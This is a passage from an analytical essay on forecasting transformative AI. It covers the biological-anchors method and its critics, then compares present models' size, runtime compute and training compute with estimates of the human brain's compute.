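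| Evolution | The compute of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra then raises this estimate a thousandfold, an adjustment she calls somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason is that machines train on far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also allows for whatever evolution has built into a baby's brain.

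She remains sceptical of the lifetime anchor because some rich company should already have built a transformative system if one needed little more compute than AlphaStar. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the unadjusted lifetime figure. She therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduces the probability of values up to 10²⁷, which moves the lifetime median to about 10²⁸.

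For the evolution anchor, she assumes that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each using 10,000 FLOP/s. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This calculation depends on how much compute a worm needs and doesn't use an estimate for the human brain. A compartment model of *C. elegans* would take roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s, which would make the total about 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Engineers can probably search for good designs more efficiently than natural selection does, which would lower the total.

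The genome anchor reflects the idea that evolution searched for short genomes that build large brains, rather than for the brains directly. Cotra doubts that engineers could soon design a network with so few parameters for its compute. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so the same reasoning implies that training a mouse-sized model that could learn a new game within an hour or so would cost only about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn this quickly, but none had succeeded.

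Cotra combines the anchors into one probability distribution, giving the most weight to the three based on brain-sized networks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, the anchors together get 90 per cent of the weight. The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that all of them are far too low.

### From FLOP to a year

The forecast date depends on how fast "effective compute" grows. This is the product of what companies spend on a training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use that compute. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarises Cotra's result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

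In a later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. We can use this rate to see how much the brain figure matters. If that figure is a hundred times too low, training a brain-sized network takes 100² = 10,000 times more compute, and the delay is:

log(10,000) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 7 years

The table applies the same growth rate to every anchor, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly what GPT-3 used. It is cruder than Cotra's model because it assumes growth never slows.

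| Anchor | Year reached | Delay if the human brain figure is 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 3.6 years |
| Short-horizon network | 2034 | 7.2 years |
| Genome | 2039 | 3.6 years |
| Medium-horizon network | 2041 | 7.2 years |
| Long-horizon network | 2047 | 7.2 years |
| Evolution | 2052 | None |

The lifetime and genome anchors use the brain figure only once, so they move half as far. The evolution anchor moves only if the error also affects the figure for worms, for example if each spike took a hundred times more arithmetic than assumed in every animal.

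The same error matters more when growth is slower. If effective compute only doubled each year, the delay for a brain-sized network would be 13 years. But the horizon matters more than this error at either growth rate. The medians for short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million, which is almost 13 years of 3.6-fold growth. Moving from the middle of Carlsmith's range to either end shifts the date by about seven years.

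### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists largely of imaginary conversations between him and earlier forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. (His Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010. The real one remembers the 1988 forecast as 2020 to 2030, though for a $10,000 machine.)

Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that forecasters can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He draws an analogy to energy, since nobody would predict that AI will match people as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. A forecaster who matches FLOP/s rather than watts needs some reason to think that brains and AI have similar compute requirements when their power requirements differ.

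Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant before companies could afford the compute. He argued that the biological estimate would tell us very little even if its dates happened to be right. Separately, he thought those dates were too late.

The objection works well against the idea that AI arrives when a computer matches the brain's speed. By 2004, supercomputers had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹³ operations a second, without producing anything close to human intelligence. The objection is less decisive against Cotra, who doesn't assume that AI will need the same amount of compute as the brain. She spreads her estimates over many powers of ten and uses existing networks to work out how much data a model needs.

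The brain still seems to provide some constraint. A sound estimate of the brain's compute would put an upper limit on how much the best possible design needs, but not on how much the first successful system will use, and forecasters want to date that first system.

### Bounds, a faster learner and a slower one

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the anchors are better for setting limits than for picking a year. If even a crude and wasteful approach becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer one could arrive sooner, so the method doesn't have to assume that today's techniques will produce transformative AI.

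In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky admits that the method is complicated and has little history, and that he trusts it less than models of how COVID-19 spreads. But he thinks we will probably reach some of the extreme milestones this century, and that reaching them would strongly suggest transformative AI is feasible.

Treating this as an upper limit also requires assuming that compute is what's missing. A company with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still need suitable training environments and a method that works. Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents concede a related point, that a distribution centred on 2050 is no longer a good upper bound if ignorance of how to build AI adds enough to the compute required. Cotra also gives a 10 per cent probability to needing more compute than evolution used, so the limit is not firm. In the simple calculation above, the lower and upper limits are 2027 and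 2052, a range that supports a claim about this century much better than a claim about any particular decade.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks the lifetime anchor deserves more weight. If engineers learned to copy how the brain learns, their system might need about as much experience as a person does. The data needs of GPT-3 or AlphaStar would then be irrelevant, because those systems learn in a different way. Cotra's economic argument would also no longer be persuasive, since companies can't buy an algorithm that nobody has discovered. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the lifetime figure almost useless for dating AI, because the compute is already affordable and the date depends on when someone discovers the algorithm.

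Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were far more pessimistic in 2023, putting the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at about 0.4 per cent. They listed ten conditions it would have to meet, estimated the chance of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results. They gave a 40 per cent chance to the condition that AI can learn faster than people do. The lifetime calculation leaves this condition out, because it counts the arithmetic involved in learning but not the time. A machine that had to learn by acting in the physical world at human speed would need decades, however many FLOP/s it had.

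They gave a 16 per cent chance to another of their conditions, that running an AI that can replace a person costs less than $25 an hour. A high estimate of the brain's compute would directly affect this probability, since it makes every hour of the AI's work more expensive. But multiplying ten estimates also compounds any pessimism they share. If each were 1.3 times higher, the product would be almost 14 times higher.

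### How the 2052 estimate went wrong

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. One reason was that she now required less of the AI, because AI that could do most AI research might soon lead to AI with the remaining abilities. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median date to 2043.

Alexander thinks the main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with brains. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured improvement was about 200 per cent. Together with some smaller errors, this led them to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually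 grew 10.7-fold.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy.

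When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimate moved to 2030. Alexander sees this as partial vindication, since correcting the growth rate alone gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. But the match is only weak evidence for the anchors, because when compute grows quickly, a model can give roughly the right decade even if its brain figure is badly wrong. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the simple calculation above reaches the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the long-horizon anchor in 2035 and the evolution anchor in 2037. These dates span only nine years, even though the anchors differ by a factor of up to ten billion.

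Alexander also reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the estimate. The more exotic anchors on either side roughly cancel out, so they mainly widened the range. The range was still too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra for treating the growth of algorithmic efficiency as a single number instead of a range.

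Alexander says Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. But the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. Progress has come mainly from more compute and better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed.

### Forecasting from what AI can do

Many forecasters now start from measurements of AI systems. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system can complete half the time. If this task horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate when it will reach a chosen length:

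months to wait = log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon) × doubling time

Extrapolating the horizon does not use the brain's FLOP/s. An eight-hour horizon must double 4.4 times to reach a month of work (about 170 hours). That takes about 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 31 months if it doubles every seven.

Forecasters still have to judge what horizon to target. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Alexander warns that this range may correspond to a very different number on METR's graph. But disagreements about the target have a limited effect on the forecast date. With a four-month doubling time, raising the target from two weeks of work to four months adds only a year.

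METR's horizon describes the tasks a finished system can do, while Cotra's describes how long a system must wait for feedback in training. Alexander uses METR's horizon to judge Cotra's, arguing that her short-horizon anchor must be wrong because systems can already do tasks that take people seconds without being transformative. But a model trained mostly to predict the next word can go on to do tasks that take people hours, which, if anything, counts in favour of short-horizon training.

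The AI Futures team's 2026 updates also consider coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. Neither measure requires an estimate of brain compute. Models based on Cotra's, including Crox's recalculation, still use brain compute because they estimate how much training a transformative system needs from her anchors.

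## What do present AI systems show about the mapping?

Forecasters who measure AI systems directly don't need estimates based on the brain, but their measurements can also be used to check those estimates. Some AI systems now do much of the work that people do on a computer, and we know roughly how much compute a few of them use. These systems may be above or below the brain, depending on whether we compare size, runtime compute or training compute.

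### Smaller than a brain

According to Mistral (2026), the French company's Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain is larger by a factor of:

10¹⁴ ÷ (1.05 × 10¹²) ≈ 95

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.05 × 10¹²) ≈ 950

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes the brain 36 to 360 times larger. At its launch in July 2026, Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. China's previous leading models had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*.

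The gap is smaller if we compare storage. At 16 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes, while the strengths of the brain's synapses would take up 59 to 590 terabytes, or 28 to 280 times as much.

Both models are mixtures of experts, so the total number of parameters measures their size, but their runtime compute depends only on the parameters active for each token (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

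### Less arithmetic per second

Mistral gives Large 4 52 billion active parameters. (The documentation for the October preview gave 49 billion, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), but the difference is too small to matter here.) At two FLOP per active parameter and 100 tokens a second, its runtime compute is:

2 × 52 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP per token

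10¹¹ × 100 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the bottom of his range. The figure for Kimi K3 is about the same. Its developers' paper, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports 104 billion active parameters, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports a speed of 62 tokens a second. Together these give about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The rate of 100 tokens a second brings the model's compute closer to the brain's, because it is about 30 times as fast as people talk. At a speaking pace, Mistral Large 4 would need only about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, some 3,000 times less than the brain. However, the calculation leaves out attention, which can add a lot of compute when the model processes a long text.

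In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored just below two of the best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on many benchmarks. Performance close to the best of that time was therefore possible at around 10¹³ FLOP/s. The companies behind the best models don't publish their sizes, so those models could be much larger than Kimi K3.

### More training than a lifetime

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known training run. That is about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would use 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, still only a fifth of what Grok 4 used.

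Grok 4 may no longer hold the record for training compute. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest run so far. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run would have passed Grok 4's total in 58 days.

Estimates of training compute for closed models are rough. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* bases its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's comments about the model's cost, which leaves a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". But even if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, the model would still have used 50 times the lifetime figure.

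| What we compare | Brain | AI system | AI system ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses and parameters | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1.05 × 10¹² (Mistral Large 4) | 1/950 to 1/95 |
| Storage | 59 to 590 terabytes | 2.1 terabytes (Mistral Large 4) | 1/280 to 1/28 |
| Runtime compute | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹³ FLOP/s (Mistral Large 4) | 1/100 |
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 500 |

Runtime and training compute support opposite conclusions about the mapping, mainly because language models learn from thousands of times more text than a person hears or reads in a lifetime.

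### Results from late 2026

AI systems now match or exceed almost everyone at some kinds of intellectual work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name, launched in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

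The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, reported in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The report is second-hand and a human mathematician took part, but if it is right, Claude contributed to a proof that no person had managed alone.

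The same newsletter calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was highly intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. These are one user's opinions, but they fit a common pattern in which a system is far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another that seems easier.

None of these results involves physical work. The fields where OpenAI says Astra leads are computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and a system could operate in all of them without a body. The results don't show whether Astra could learn to fold laundry or look after a patient, with or without more compute.

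Present AI systems also differ from brains in how they learn while in use. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls the capacity to grow and develop a stark contrast between present AI systems and living things. A trained language model's weights normally stay the same while it is in use. It can refer back to what it has read, but Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 can each take in at most a million tokens at once. Someone who listened to speech for twelve hours a day would hear that much in about a week. Beyond that limit, the system has to drop or summarise its earlier experience, whereas a person's synapses change throughout.

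At least three explanations could account for why AI systems much smaller than a brain are so capable yet still lack some human abilities. The brain figure may be a sound upper bound, which is consistent with many tasks needing much less compute. Capability may depend little on brain-like size. Or the brain may use the rest of its compute for the abilities that AI systems still lack.

### Was the brain figure an upper bound?

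Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain, given the right software, but did not claim that this much is required. A model that does research-level mathematics at around 10¹³ FLOP/s would therefore be consistent with that estimate.

But present language models don't confirm the bound, because an upper bound for everything the brain does has to cover the ability that takes the most compute to reproduce, and we don't know which ability that is. Movement or lifelong learning could need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and language models could still be as good at mathematics as they are now. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. If he is right, that would be better evidence for the bound, provided Astra runs on less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but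 OpenAI hasn't published its runtime compute.

The claim is also hard to refute, because it includes the condition "given the right software". The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies could therefore give one system far more computing power than the central estimate for the brain. If that system still couldn't do something a child can do, a defender of the estimate could say, perhaps correctly, that the software was wrong.

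The lifetime figure has done worse as an upper bound. At Epoch AI's growth rate of about fivefold a year, the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2021, nearly four years before Grok 4. No system then could do what a 32-year-old can. Cotra's thousandfold adjustment raises the figure to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used, but it is based mainly on how artificial networks behave rather than on the brain.

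### Does brain-like size matter?

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

The argument's figures still fit a recent model. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and covers more facts and languages than any person could. But the argument compares learners that get very different amounts of language for their size. By the generous estimate from earlier, a person hears a billion tokens in 20 years, or at most one token for every 100,000 synapses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. People can't know facts they have never come across, so knowing fewer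 facts doesn't show that their synapses store less. Much of the brain's capacity also goes into seeing, moving and remembering events, which tests of general knowledge don't measure.

It seems right to compare the mapping with a more cautious version of Hinton's argument, which is that the number of connections a learner needs depends on how much data it has. A brain may need many connections to learn from little experience, while a network with plenty of text can do well with fewer. If so, no fixed number of parameters corresponds to 10¹⁴ synapses, and a model that reaches 10¹⁴ parameters won't have crossed any particular threshold.

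Size and training compute aren't reliable guides even to which AI system is more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked other companies' improvements in method.

The evidence counts against treating the brain's size as a milestone in scaling AI systems, but scale still matters. OpenAI trained Astra on more chips than any model before it, and Moonshot built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Companies wouldn't keep paying for this scale if it didn't help.

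### What might the remaining compute be for?

If present systems have 1% of the brain's runtime compute and lack some of its abilities, those abilities might need the other 99%. The same explanation could be given for any gap, so it helps to estimate how much compute particular abilities would take.

Learning on the job doesn't seem to need as much compute as the central estimate for the brain. If Mistral Large 4 updated its active weights after every token, it would need six FLOP per active weight instead of two. Its compute would rise from 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, still only about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. The harder problem is probably finding a method that produces lasting learning from a few examples without damaging what the network has already learned.

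Physical work is a better candidate. A robot has to process what it sees fast enough to react. Suppose it takes in ten images a second, each worth 500 tokens, and runs a model of Mistral Large 4's size on all of them:

10 × 500 × 10¹¹ = 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is half the central brain figure, and 50 times what the same model needs for writing. But a robot may not need such a large model for every image. A fruit fly walks, flies and courts with a brain that takes at most about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s to simulate with simple units, if those units are detailed enough. There is also much less recorded robot experience to train on than text, so a shortage of data could explain robots' limits equally well.

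A direct test would be to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Training a dense network with 10¹⁴ parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 18 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, companies would reach that scale less than two years after Grok 4. If such a network suddenly learned from a few examples or controlled a body well, the case that these abilities depend on the brain's size would be much stronger. If it only improved gradually on what smaller models already do, something other than size would have to explain the missing abilities.

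### Why the exchange rate moves

If a system with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matched a person at a certain job, that figure might be out of date within a year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less arithmetic. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of scale as its predecessor, Kimi K2, because of changes in its design, training method and data.

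Prices are broader but less direct evidence. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) reports that Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes an annual survey of the field, estimates a fall of about 47 per cent every quarter since 2023. That is nearly 13-fold a year, close to the bottom of Epoch's range. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that prices for a given performance are falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

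The price of a task has several parts:

price = FLOP per token × tokens per task × price per FLOP

Better algorithms reduce the first two, while cheaper chips and lower profit margins reduce the third. If the whole fall came from better algorithms, a job that takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s now would take about 10¹⁴ in a year at the slow rate and 10¹² at the fast one. The real change is smaller, but even a tenfold fall in required compute each year would cross Carlsmith's entire range in four years.

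FLOP/s may also be a poor measure of how fast a chip runs a model. Bogaart and colleagues report that gains in chips' actual performance when running models can be much larger than you would expect from their FLOP/s, so Epoch AI has built a separate index of that performance.

Longer reasoning changes the comparison in a different way, by increasing the total FLOP per answer but not the FLOP/s. Many systems now write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. If Mistral Large 4 answers in 200 tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP and takes two seconds. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much, and takes about 17 minutes. An operator can also run 100 copies in parallel, which brings the total to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without adding parameters to the model.

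We could compare total compute per task instead. If a person's brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a 40-hour week. With that much compute, Mistral Large 4 could write 1.4 billion tokens. Whether those tokens would be worth more than the person's week depends on the job and on how well the system uses long reasoning, which engineers keep improving.

OpenAI has published data that show how much can change after pretraining, the basic training on text. It measured its models' perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress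 between them came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

The inference has weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the models don't all divide text into tokens the same way, which affects their scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement. But even a moderate version of the finding would mean that we can no longer infer much about what a model can do from how much pretraining it had.

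A model's performance can change without further training. In Benaich's survey, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5 per cent of 100 software problems at first, and 65.5 per cent when it had better tools, context and feedback. With only 100 problems, some of that gain could be luck, but the same model's score on security tasks also varied greatly with the software around it. Estimates of the FLOP/s needed to match human performance on such tests could therefore differ even for the same network.

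### Counting brains in data centres

People still use estimates of the brain's compute as a unit. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates how many human brains' worth of machine thinking the world's energy could support. He uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He gets the lower limit, which is Carlsmith's central figure, by counting only spikes at synapses. He gets higher values by adding dendrites, and then slower chemical signals and glia.

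For 2024, Sharma starts with the 47 billion watts that data centres used. He assumes that 5 to 30 per cent of their computing was machine learning, divides by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads, and takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency:

0.05 × 4.7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

0.30 × 4.7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s

This equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, or ten times as many at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Sharma calls the brain a rough yardstick and says he isn't claiming that many FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

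The same computing power could run roughly 170 million to a billion copies of Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens a second, which is about a thousand times Sharma's number of brains. The number of copies, together with evidence of what each can do, would be a better guide to how much work AI could do than the number of brains.

Similar conversions matter for the ethics of AI. Shiller estimates how many "digital minds" there could be, meaning AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and flexible intelligence that make them natural candidates for moral consideration. In one method, he predicts demand for such systems, use by use. In the other, he projects the capacity of AI chips and converts it into a number of individuals. He notes that earlier estimates, including one by Carlsmith, counted basic operations, which avoids deciding where one AI individual ends and another begins.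 Counting operations still requires deciding what a given number of them amounts to.

That decision can change the result a hundredfold. A data centre with 700,000 H100 chips could support 700,000 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 70 million if a mind needs no more compute than Mistral Large 4. Shiller's overall forecast is less sensitive to this decision, because he expects demand to limit the number of minds more often than compute does. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several powers of ten.

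Epoch AI has estimated how many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could soon exist. According to Stewart, its upper bound is nearly 2 billion, assuming the agents run on cheap models. This kind of estimate doesn't need a figure for the brain, because it depends on the compute needed to run a particular model, which engineers can measure.
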